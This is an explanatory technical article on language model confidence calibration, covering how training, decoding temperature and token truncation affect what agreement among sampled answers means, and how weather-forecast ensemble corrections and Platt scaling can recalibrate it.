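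*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared models that had the same starting point but different further training. After reinforcement learning, a model's confidence before it began to reason only weakly predicted whether it would solve the problem. Its confidence was better at distinguishing right attempts from wrong ones after it had committed to a line of reasoning.

### Training that restores or rewards calibration

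Supervised fine-tuning can restore some of the lost calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an already tuned model, in three ways on the same data. They measured confidence by the probability of the chosen label or, for open-ended questions, by a yes-or-no version of P(True). The table gives averages over seven tasks.

| Additional training | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
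|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 81% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment tests whether more training can restore calibration. Supervised training restored it and also raised accuracy. Neither of the other methods increased calibration error from its starting level, and Xie and colleagues attribute the small improvements to higher accuracy. Part of the supervised model's advantage may come from practice, because its training data included questions about whether an answer was correct.

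Other researchers change the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method by Damani and colleagues called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), in which the model states a confidence q with each answer. With r equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = r − (q − r)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward reaches its maximum, p², when q equals p. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability of being right.

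The penalty must be bounded, because an unbounded one can make a deliberately wrong answer earn more than the best available answer. Suppose the best available answer has a 10% chance of being right. Under the Brier penalty, giving it with 10% confidence earns 0.01 on average, slightly more than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Under a logarithmic penalty, which is unbounded, it would earn −0.23 on average, less than the deliberately wrong answer.

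Rewarding a model for stating its confidence accurately does not necessarily make disagreement among its samples informative. In the earlier example, answer A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. Under RLCR, the average reward is 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B, so always answering A still maximizes the reward. The model's stated confidence of 60% would be correct, but all its samples would agree. Someone who measured confidence by agreement would see no improvement.

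Many of the newer methods also work on stated confidence. Ma and colleagues found that RLCR reduced accuracy compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, which they attribute to a conflict between the goals of accuracy and calibration when both influence the same tokens. Their own method applies separate rewards to the reasoning and the confidence statement. On five mathematics benchmarks, it cut the expected calibration error of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to estimate how likely they are to solve a problem before reasoning about it, and how likely their answer is to be right afterward.

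Training that improves calibration can also worsen discrimination. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) added a supervised calibration step before reinforcement learning. On tests unlike the training data, this step alone reduced the expected calibration error from 0.47 to 0.25 but also lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. Following it with reinforcement learning that took confidence into account gave the best overall results.

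For training to make disagreement itself informative, the reward has to act on the probabilities of the answers. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes such a reward for models that choose from a fixed list of options. The model samples an option and receives 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability it had given that option. Suppose it chooses A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, but A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. The average reward is then −0.3 for choosing A and +0.3 for choosing B, so training shifts probability from A to B until A reaches 0.6, where both averages are zero. On average, this training follows the gradient of the Brier score. Applying it to free text would require estimating the total probability of all wordings with the same meaning, which is harder than obtaining the probability of one option.

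When developers have no answer key, some reward a model for giving the majority answer among its own samples. This raises agreement whether or not the answers are right, so high agreement in the trained model is poor evidence that an answer is correct. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that such training can reinforce wrong answers until performance collapses, and that drawing 16 or more samples per question speeds up the collapse.

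## How does the decoding temperature change what disagreement means?

Studies of agreement among sampled answers have used temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, often without explaining the choice. Temperature controls how much the samples differ, as the size of the perturbations does in a weather ensemble, so it also affects what a given amount of disagreement implies about error. It can also change which questions show the most disagreement.

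### What temperature perturbs

Weather perturbations represent possible errors in the starting state or the model, but temperature does not represent any particular source of error. It raises the probabilities a model already has to a power and rescales them to add up to one:

p_T(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σⱼ p(j)^(1/T)

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this gives the same result as dividing the token scores by T. It also restates an older theorem that, of all distributions with a chosen entropy, the rescaled one is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Temperature therefore changes the amount of variety while otherwise altering the model's probabilities as little as possible, and it adds no information about where the model might be wrong.

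For numerical answers, raising the temperature resembles stretching an ensemble around its mean. If a model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ at temperature 1, rescaling that distribution at temperature T gives a normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of σ√T. A temperature of 4 therefore doubles the spread without changing any bias.

A language model samples from the distribution that training produced only when the temperature is 1 and no tokens are excluded. Base models are usually well calibrated when they answer directly, but this finding comes from samples at temperature 1, and there is no reason to expect it to hold at 0.5 or 2.

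### One set of probabilities, three levels of agreement

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model answers a question wrongly with probability 0.7, correctly with probability 0.2, and with a different wrong answer with probability 0.1. The probability of the most common answer rises to 0.91 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.52 at a temperature of 2. That answer is wrong at all three temperatures, but a user who sees it in nine of ten samples will probably trust it more than a user who sees it in five.

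The table extends the earlier calculation to other temperatures. As before, the model is calibrated, and its three answers are right on 70%, 20% and 10% of such questions.

| Temperature | Agreement | Chance that ten samples all match | Pairwise disagreement | Error rate of a single sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 38% | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 3% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.2% | 0.61 | 0.56 |

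Disagreement equals the error rate only at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the samples disagree half as often as they are wrong, so a forecaster would call the ensemble underdispersive. At 2, the ensemble is slightly overdispersive. The same model's most common answer is right on 70% of the questions at every temperature.

### Temperature can reverse the order of certainty

Temperature can change the order of agreement scores as well as stretch or compress them, so it can affect discrimination as well as calibration. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives one answer to question A with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. On question B, it gives one answer with probability 0.55 and nine others with probability 0.05 each, so agreement is higher on A. At a temperature of 0.5, agreement is 0.69 on A and 0.93 on B. The order switches at a temperature of about 0.91.

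Cooling favours B because the leading answer's rivals are individually weak. On A, the leading answer is only 1.5 times as probable as its rival, and squaring the probabilities raises that ratio to 2.25. On B, the ratio to each rival goes from 11 to 121. Mattei and Loureiro give a general formula for this sensitivity. With β = 1/T and H for the entropy,

dH/dβ = −β Var(z)

where Var(z) is the variance of the scores under the model's own probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the variance is 0.04 for A and 1.42 for B, so B's entropy changes about 36 times as fast.

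If half the questions in a test resemble A and half resemble B, and the model's top answer is right 60% of the time on the first kind and 55% on the second, the exact probabilities give an AUROC of 0.53 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the AUROC is 0.47, which is worse than guessing. This reversal requires at least three possible answers. With only two, the top answer's probability determines the other's, so every temperature ranks the questions in the same order.

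### Temperature acts on one token at a time

The arithmetic so far is exact when each answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. Rescaling the probabilities of longer answers would require summing over every possible text, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ texts of ten tokens. Programs instead apply the temperature separately at each token. Mattei and Loureiro cite earlier work in which an approximation to whole-text rescaling gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than the usual per-token method.

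For a single choice among tokens, a higher temperature always raises the entropy and lowers the probability of the leading option, unless all options are equally likely. Mattei and Loureiro show that this does not always hold for sequences. Their counterexample is a toy model that writes two tokens, each either 0 or 1. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second token is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 0, the second token is 0 with probability 0.99.

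The entropy of the two-token text is 1.077 at a temperature of 0.1, 1.053 at 0.5 and 1.074 at 1. It falls at first because raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the text less likely to start with a 1 (52% instead of 60%), and the second token varies much only after a 1. The drop is only about 2%, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether the effect matters in real language models.

Examples with larger effects are easy to construct. Suppose a model solving a mathematics problem takes one first step 60% of the time, and that step leads to any of ten answers with equal probability. The other first step always leads to an eleventh answer.

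| Temperature | Chance of the usual first step | Agreement | Entropy of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.31 | 2.21 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.40 | 2.05 |
| 2 | 55% | 0.45 | 1.96 |

Here the samples agree more as the temperature rises, because they take the usual first step less often.

Temperature can also change the majority answer when one answer has several wordings. Suppose a model gives "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" with probability 0.2 each, and "Sydney" with probability 0.4. Canberra has 60% of the probability at a temperature of 1, but only 43% at 0.5. Greedy decoding always produces "Sydney". A user who compares agreement at two temperatures may therefore be measuring support for two different answers.

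### What temperature sweeps have found

Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, measured how well several uncertainty scores predicted GPT-3.5-Turbo's errors at four temperatures. The table compares the AUROC of semantic entropy with that of their own method, Inv-Entropy, which also rewords the question. SciQ is a set of science exam questions. (The caption of the SciQ results names TriviaQA, but the figures match those given for SciQ elsewhere in the paper.)

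| Temperature | TriviaQA, semantic entropy | TriviaQA, Inv-Entropy | SciQ, semantic entropy | SciQ, Inv-Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.579 | 0.870 | 0.548 | 0.767 |
| 0.7 | 0.679 | 0.795 | 0.679 | 0.800 |
| 1.0 | 0.700 | 0.827 | 0.699 | 0.754 |
| 1.4 | 0.732 | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.795 |

Semantic entropy was barely better than chance at predicting errors on SciQ when the temperature was 0.3, but fairly good when it was 1.4. Its score rose by several times the standard deviation of the individual scores, which is about 0.04. Simpler measures of how much the samples differed also improved on SciQ as the temperature rose. P(True), which comes from asking the model about its own answer, stayed between 0.52 and 0.57. If the answers that Song and colleagues graded were also sampled at the higher temperatures, some of the improvement may come from errors that the higher temperature caused,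 which are easy to detect.

The comparison between methods depends heavily on the temperature. On SciQ, Inv-Entropy's lead over semantic entropy was 0.22 at a temperature of 0.3 and 0.02 at 1.4. The semantic entropy scores in the paper's main comparison match those from the temperature sweep at 0.3 for TriviaQA and 0.7 for SciQ. Inv-Entropy's reported advantage on TriviaQA therefore seems to come from the temperature at which semantic entropy did worst.

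Song and colleagues also counted the questions on which each uncertainty measure rose with temperature. Semantic entropy rose at every step from 0.3 to 1.4 on only 2–4% of questions, depending on the dataset. It was higher at 1.4 than at 0.3 on 26% of TriviaQA questions and 78% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. They propose using such counts to judge uncertainty measures without an answer key, assuming that uncertainty should rise with temperature. That assumption is doubtful because a model that is practically certain of an answer should keep giving it at moderate temperatures, and the entropy of longer answers can fall as the temperature rises.

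Other sweeps found less effect. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, a study of several copies of a model debating a question, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised the temperature to get more varied answers from Qwen2.5-7B. Five samples contained an average of 1.18 different answers at a temperature of 0.8, 1.45 at 1.0 and 1.42 at 1.2. Zhu and colleagues report that higher temperatures mostly varied the reasoning and the language. For example, the model often gave the same answer in Chinese or Korean. Accuracy fell slightly, from 75% at 1.0 to 73% at 1.2.

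*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* tested a different signal: whether the entropy of the model's final answers ever rises during a written solution. The method measures this entropy by sampling five completions at each step. On 300 GSM8K problems, solutions in which the entropy never rose were more accurate than the others by 23 percentage points at a temperature of 0.3, 17 at 0.5, 22 at 0.7 and 14 at 1.0. This gap shows no steady trend with temperature, and the experiment is too small to reveal one, because the 95% confidence interval at 0.7 runs from about 10 to 34 points.

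Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, tested a small Qwen3 model on programming problems at temperatures from 0.6 to 3.0. They measured the chance that at least one of 100 attempts worked, and how much the structure of the working programs differed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the temperature from their standard setting of 0.8 to the best one, 2.6, increased the chance of success from 85% to 91% and structural variety from 0.07 to 0.18. A version they had retrained to give varied solutions reached 96% and 0.26 at a temperature of 0.8. The original model did not reach that level of variety at any temperature, and its performance dropped steeply near 3.0. Raising the temperature produced some alternative solutions, but it could not produce approaches to which the model gave almost no probability.

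### Why the sweeps disagree

One reason is that models start with different amounts of spread. Take again the calibrated model whose top answer has probability 0.9 on half the questions and 0.6 on the other half, with two possible answers to each question. A second model has the same top answers and the same accuracy, but further training has sharpened its probabilities as much as a temperature of 0.25 would, to 0.9998 and 0.84. A tester marks each model's top answer and uses agreement among five samples to predict whether it is right. This gives the following AUROCs:

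| Temperature | Calibrated model | Sharpened model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Five samples best separate easy questions from hard ones when they nearly always agree on the easy ones and often differ on the hard ones. At a temperature of 0.5, the sharpened model's samples usually agree on both kinds, so most questions tie in measured disagreement. At a temperature of 2, the calibrated model's samples often differ even on easy questions. With unlimited samples, both models would have an AUROC of 0.70 at every temperature in the table. The results for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model with extensive further training, resemble the right-hand column.

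The table also shows that the best temperature for ranking answers may not be the best for calibration. The calibrated model ranks its answers better at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1, but its underlying probabilities match its accuracy only at 1.

The effect of temperature also depends on the mix of questions. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, using four models on programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs. When they plotted each question's success rate against temperature, nearly every curve had one of two shapes. The success rate only fell as the temperature rose if the model was right at a temperature of zero, and it rose to a single peak before falling if the model was wrong at zero.

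Orly and colleagues did not measure disagreement, but their curves suggest that raising the temperature could make it either a better or a worse predictor of error. A higher temperature creates disagreement that falsely signals an error when the greedy answer is right, but it can also bring out the right answer when the greedy answer is wrong, which makes the disagreement a useful warning. Whether a higher temperature improves the AUROC of disagreement may therefore depend on how much of each kind it adds.

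The most effective temperature also varied with a question's difficulty, and a narrower range of temperatures worked well on harder questions. The best temperature for easy trivia may therefore differ from the best for competition mathematics, even for the same model. Orly and colleagues found that the best possible mix of temperatures beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts. Adjusting a single temperature to the number of attempts achieved much of that gain.

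Researchers also measure different things. Zhu and colleagues counted distinct answers, Fithian and colleagues compared the structure of working programs, and Song and colleagues tested whether disagreement predicted errors. Changing the temperature could leave the number of distinct answers the same but still change which questions get more than one distinct answer.

### Excluding unlikely tokens

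At high temperatures, a model with a large vocabulary can often pick unsuitable tokens because there are so many of them. Suppose a model gives 99% of its probability to one suitable token and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over 100,000 unsuitable ones. At a temperature of 1.2, the chance of picking an unsuitable token is 13%. At 1.5 it is 68%, and at 2 it is 97%. Real probabilities are less even, but the calculation shows why text can become incoherent within a fairly narrow range of temperatures. Disagreement caused by these tokens doesn't indicate how difficult the question is.

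Excluding unlikely tokens prevents this, but it also changes agreement. Besides top-k and nucleus sampling (also called top-p), some programs offer min-p sampling, which keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's. The table shows each method applied to questions A and B at a temperature of 1, with every answer treated as a single token.

| Rule | Agreement on A (0.6 and 0.4) | Agreement on B (0.55 and nine answers at 0.05) |
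|---|---|---|
| No exclusion | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Top-k, keeping 5 tokens | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Nucleus, total of 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Min-p, fraction of 0.1 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

All three rules reverse the order of the two questions. Min-p distorts disagreement the most here because it removes every alternative on B, each of which has a probability of 0.05, just below a tenth of the leading answer's 0.55. An answer with a probability of only 0.55 then looks certain, however many samples the user draws. Nucleus sampling with a total of 0.9 has the same effect on any question whose leading answer has a probability of at least 0.9. Answers at 0.91 and 0.999 both get perfect agreement, although a calibrated model would be wrong 9% of the time on the first and 0.1% on the second.

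Truncation may also have limited the effect of temperature in some sweeps. Zhu and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 for their standard runs, and Fithian and colleagues used 0.95. If they kept these thresholds in their temperature tests, many of the tokens that a higher temperature would have made more likely were excluded from sampling.

Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, gave three families of open models the first three to five tokens of a passage and compared the next few tokens, generated with different decoding methods, with those in the training data. Their score is meant to estimate the effective number of distinguishable continuations, after allowing for differences between the openings.

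| Source of the continuations | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 339 | 263 | 260 |
| Sampling without exclusion | 297 | 242 | 239 |
| Nucleus sampling | 287 | 232 | 230 |
| Greedy decoding | 219 | 176 | 179 |

Nucleus sampling narrowed the range, but the gap between the training data and sampling without truncation was two to four times as large as that narrowing. Removing truncation therefore restores a model's own distribution, which may still have too little variety. The absolute scores need careful interpretation because they must still reflect much of the variation between openings. Greedy decoding produces only one continuation for each opening, yet it scored about two-thirds as high as the training data. The test also covers fragments of two to four tokens, and the results may differ for answers to questions.

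### What a claim about reliability needs to report

The frequency of confident errors depends on the decoding temperature. If a question has two possible answers and a model gives the wrong one with probability 0.9 at a temperature of 1, there is a 21% chance that 15 samples at that temperature will all be wrong. In the test that Tan and colleagues used, which takes 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5, the chance would be 83%.

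Thresholds have the same problem. For a calibrated model and questions with two possible answers, agreement of 0.8 over many samples at temperature 1 means the majority answer is right 80% of the time. The same agreement means 67% at temperature 0.5 and 94% at temperature 2. A user who knows the temperature can convert between these figures, but the conversion fails when questions have more than two answers. At temperature 0.5, agreement of 0.93 on question B corresponds to an original probability of 0.55, while agreement of 0.69 on question A corresponds to 0.60, and the user cannot tell from agreement alone which conversion applies.

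A claim such as "answers with agreement above 0.8 are right 90% of the time" should therefore include the temperature, any rule for excluding tokens and the number of samples. It should also make clear whether the marked answer was the majority answer or one generated separately, and if separately, at what temperature. If a program combines temperature with truncation, the order in which it applies them also affects agreement. For answer probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, applying a temperature of 2 and then nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 gives agreement of 0.52. Truncating first gives 0.65.

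Anyone who changes one of these settings has to check the claim again on questions with known answers. The same questions can also be used to choose a better temperature, which is a form of recalibration.

Users cannot always choose the temperature. Ding could not set it for the Claude models, so their levels of agreement reflect whatever decoding Anthropic applied. Low disagreement could then come from the model's probabilities or from how the provider samples from them, and a user who sees only the answers can't separate the two. The user can still measure how often answers are right at each level of agreement, but those measurements could become outdated if the provider changes its settings, even if the model stays the same.

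## Can an ensemble with too little spread be corrected afterwards?

Weather forecasters routinely correct an ensemble after running it, using past errors to estimate how much error to expect from a given spread. These corrections can give a forecast the right width on average even if day-to-day changes in the ensemble's spread don't help predict its error. The same calculation can turn agreement among a language model's sampled answers into a probability that the answer is correct, and it also shows whether agreement helps predict correctness at all.

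### Two corrections from 2005

Statisticians at the University of Washington published two correction methods in a 2005 issue of Monthly Weather Review. They tested both on two-day forecasts for the Pacific Northwest from a five-member ensemble that ran in the first half of 2000.

Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, replaced the ensemble with a normal distribution. If the members are interchangeable, this distribution has

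mean = a + b × ensemble mean

variance = c + d × ensemble variance

The coefficients a and b remove a consistent bias, while c and d set the width. The Washington members started from different weather centres' estimates of the atmosphere, so Gneiting and colleagues gave each member its own weight in the mean. They refitted the coefficients for each forecast, choosing the values that gave the best continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) over the previous 40 days.

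Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005), in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, kept the members separate. They drew a normal curve around each bias-corrected forecast and added the curves together:

p(y) = Σ wₖ N(y; aₖ + bₖfₖ, σ²)

Here fₖ is member k's forecast and wₖ is the estimated probability that this member is the best one. One day in June 2000, two members forecast about 284 K (11 °C) for Packwood, Washington, and the other three forecast about 291 K, so the combined curve had two peaks. The observed temperature was 292.6 K, higher than any member's forecast, but it fell inside the corrected 90% interval because each curve extends beyond the forecast at its centre.

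The variance of the combined forecast is the weighted variance of the corrected members plus σ², the variance of the error that would remain even if forecasters knew which member was best. Raftery and colleagues use this to explain how an ensemble's spread can rise and fall with its error and still be too small. The spread measures only the differences between members, so it leaves out σ².

The range of five calibrated members should contain 66.7% of observations, so the table uses that level for all the temperature forecasts.

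| | Observations inside the 66.7% interval | Average width | Root mean square error | CRPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 28.7% | 2.5 °C | 3.18 °C | 2.07 |
| Ensemble with bias removed | 31.1% | 2.4 °C | 2.95 °C | 1.89 |
| Regression | 68.6% | 5.4 °C | 2.91 °C | 1.61 |
| Model averaging | 66.9% | 5.3 °C | 2.94 °C | 1.62 |

Both methods roughly doubled the width and achieved almost the right coverage. Compared with the bias-corrected ensemble, the regression reduced the error of the central forecast by only 1% but improved the CRPS by 15%, so nearly all the gain came from correcting the width.

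For sea-level pressure, the regression reduced the error by 8% and the CRPS by 16% in the same comparison. Removing bias alone worsened coverage from 54% to 41%, because correcting each member separately pulled the members closer together.

### What a slope of zero means

If spread is unrelated to error, the best value of d is zero and the forecast has the same variance, c, every day. Suppose a forecaster removes the bias from two ensembles and sorts the days into three equal groups by ensemble variance.

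| Ensemble variance | Average squared error, ensemble A | Average squared error, ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 6.1 |

In both ensembles the average squared error is 6, three times the average variance. A least-squares fit gives d as the covariance of the ensemble variance and the squared error, divided by the variance of the ensemble variance. For ensemble A, d is 1.5/0.667 = 2.25 and c is 6 − 2.25 × 2 = 1.5. The corrected variances are 3.75, 6 and 8.25, close to the actual squared errors.

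For B the slope is −0.05. The forecaster would set it to zero, which gives a variance of 6 every day. Both corrected forecasts have the right average width, but only A's distinguishes days when the error is likely to be small from days when it is likely to be large. Tripling B's variance instead would give 3, 6 and 9, which is right on average but wrong on two days in three.

Gneiting and colleagues found a real case like B in a pressure forecast on 25 May 2000, for which the fit gave c = 5.74 and d = 0.00. The correlation between ensemble variance and squared error was only 0.11 over the training days, compared with 0.33 over the whole half-year. At Hope Airport in British Columbia, the members ranged over 13.1 millibars, but the corrected 66.7% interval was only 4.6 millibars wide and contained the observed pressure. Most of the daily fits for pressure gave a d near zero, so day-to-day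 changes in spread contributed little to the 16% gain.

The slope d can also be near zero because the spread is measured poorly. Three of the five members started from analyses by the same centre, and their pressure forecasts were nearly identical. When Gneiting and colleagues dropped members that added nothing and recalculated the variance, d was mostly above zero. The slope is also uninformative if the spread hardly varies, because past errors then can't be used to estimate c and d separately.

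Jewson proposed testing whether a correction would ignore a spread that contained no information. Regression passes because d can be zero. Jewson objected that an early version of Raftery and colleagues' method fails because it always adds the variance between members to the forecast variance. This made little practical difference in the temperature tests, where the two methods scored nearly the same.

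### Regressing correctness on agreement

The same fit works for a language model if correctness takes the place of squared error:

probability of a right answer = α + β × agreement

Suppose two models each answer 300 marked questions, 100 at each of three levels of agreement.

| Agreement | Right answers, model A | Right answers, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 30% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 45% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 45% |

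Both models are badly overconfident, with an expected calibration error of 0.35. For A, the fit gives α = −0.15 and β = 0.75, which turns agreement of 1.0 into a probability of 60%. For B, β is zero and every answer gets 45%. The correction lowers the calibration error to zero for both models. However, only A's agreement can help a user choose which answers to check, because it has an AUROC of 0.63, while B's has an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. A user can therefore tell whether disagreement is informative from the slope β, but not from the calibration error after correction.

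Ding's figures for GPQA allow a rough version of this test. GPT-4.1's majority answer was right about 17 percentage points more often when agreement was at least 0.8 than when it was lower. For mini with written reasoning, the gap was about 34 points.

In practice, researchers usually fit an S-shaped curve, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1. This is Platt scaling:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β log(q / (1 − q))

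where q is the original confidence and p the corrected one. Rescaling confidence with a temperature alone, without drawing new samples, is the special case in which α is zero and β is 1/T. However high the temperature, a confidence above one half then stays above one half.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) shows how much this matters when small models state their confidence in words. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma3-1B had a calibration error of 0.687. The best temperature reduced it to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. A model that always had 50% confidence and was right 24% of the time, roughly the rate for guessing among four options, would have an error of about 0.26. Jewson's single multiplier for weather spread failed for a related reason.

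### Faults that no mapping can mend

A mapping that always rises with confidence doesn't change the order of the answers, so it can't improve the AUROC. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) makes this point about temperature scaling on questions with four options. The point holds when the mapping is applied to a single score, but a temperature applied to three or more options can change the order of the questions by confidence, as it did with questions A and B earlier.

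Some mappings lose part of the ranking. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down, and answers on the same step receive the same probability. In the tests on small models, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, while Platt scaling kept them all.

A mapping from agreement to probability gives all unanimous answers the same probability, so it cannot pick out the errors among them. It also cannot supply a better answer. It can lower the confidence in "aluminum" but cannot suggest "magnesium", whereas a corrected temperature forecast can shift towards the truth or extend beyond the range of the ensemble members, as at Packwood.

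For numerical answers, a user could use Raftery and colleagues' method and draw a probability curve around each sampled number, with a width based on past errors. This would give some probability to values that no sample contained. Answers in words have no neighbouring values, so the method has no obvious equivalent for them.

### Fitting one temperature before sampling

Lamb and colleagues changed the ensemble itself by fitting a single temperature on questions with known answers, then drawing new samples at that temperature. Because this changes which answers appear, it can improve discrimination as well as calibration.

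They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD, whose questions come with a passage containing the answer. For each model and dataset, they fitted the temperature on about 60,000 questions to make the tokens of the known answers more probable. One version of the fit also rewarded flatter probabilities wherever the model's top token was wrong. They used another 2,000 questions to choose the final settings and 2,000 more for the test, with ten samples per question.

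The table shows the calibration error of agreement. Lamb and colleagues put equal numbers of questions in each bin.

| Model | Questions | Temperature labelled 1.0 | Temperature labelled 0.5 | Fitted | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | TriviaQA | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 | 1.26 |
| Llama | Natural Questions | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 | 2.00 |
| Llama | SQuAD | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 1.38 |
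| Qwen | TriviaQA | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 | 1.80 |
| Qwen | Natural Questions | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 | 2.41 |
| Qwen | SQuAD | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 1.75 |
| Ministral | TriviaQA | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.064 | 1.18 |
| Ministral | Natural Questions | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.055 | 1.70 |
| Ministral | SQuAD | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.104 | 1.09 |

Fitting a temperature helped most on Natural Questions, where the models were least accurate. Across the seven confidence measures that Lamb and colleagues compared, the fitted temperatures ranged from 1.00 to 2.41.

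Fitting also improved how well the entropy of Qwen's grouped answers separated right answers from wrong ones:

| AUROC of entropy, Qwen | Labelled 1.0 | Labelled 0.5 | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.853 |
| Natural Questions | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.769 |
| SQuAD | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.780 |

The largest gain in AUROC, 0.11 on SQuAD, is based on only about 110 errors, because Qwen answers about 94% of the test questions correctly. With so few errors, the choice of questions alone makes an AUROC uncertain by about 0.03. This is several times the reported standard error, which reflects only variation between repeated runs. The gain is still unlikely to be due to chance.

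In all six rows for TriviaQA and Natural Questions in the calibration table, a temperature of 1.0 gives a higher calibration error than either 0.5 or the fitted temperature. This is odd because 1.0 lies between 0.5 and every fitted value in the table. A middle temperature may well have the lowest error of the three, but it should not have the highest.

Lamb and colleagues may have swapped the labels for temperatures 0.5 and 1.0. For Ministral on TriviaQA, the fitted temperature was exactly 1.00 for five of the seven measures, so the results should match those for a fixed temperature of 1.0. For four of the five, the calibration errors instead match those labelled 0.5 to within 0.001. With the labels reversed, Qwen's AUROC on SQuAD would rise with temperature, from 0.569 at 0.5 to 0.666 at 1.0 and 0.780 at the fitted value. That would agree with Song and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5-Turbo,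 and with the finding that instruction-tuned models are usually overconfident at a temperature of 1. Fitting the temperature gave Qwen its best AUROC on all three datasets, whichever labels are right.

Two corrections that were more flexible did worse. One used a small network to choose a different temperature for each token, and Lamb and colleagues think it overfitted to common words that carry little meaning. The other was a version of Platt scaling with two parameters for every token in the vocabulary. Its results were nearly identical to the results labelled 0.5 (0.314 against 0.319 for Qwen on Natural Questions). If that label should read 1.0, the training had barely changed the model, and we can learn little about Platt scaling from the comparison.

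Lamb and colleagues also varied the number of samples from 5 to 25, using Llama on Natural Questions. The calibration error fell as the number rose, though little after about ten, while the AUROC stayed about the same. Part of the improvement probably comes from agreement being less biased upward when there are more samples. A correction fitted to agreement among five samples would therefore be slightly wrong for 20, even with the same model and questions.

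### Does a correction survive new questions or a new model?

Lamb and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each combination of model and dataset, and did not test whether any of them worked elsewhere. They defend this as normal practice, comparable to adapting a model to a new subject. Their results suggest that a temperature fitted in one setting would often be wrong in another. Llama's fitted temperature was 1.26 for TriviaQA and 2.00 for Natural Questions, though both are sets of short factual questions. If a model gives one of two possible answers a probability of 0.95, a temperature of 1.26 lowers this to 0.91 and a temperature of 2.00 lowers it to 0.81.

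*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression to confidence scores for mathematics questions. The fitted mappings transferred unevenly between datasets and between models, and success in one direction did not guarantee success in the other. This may be because a mapping fitted to a wide range of confidence scores also covers a narrower range, but not the reverse.

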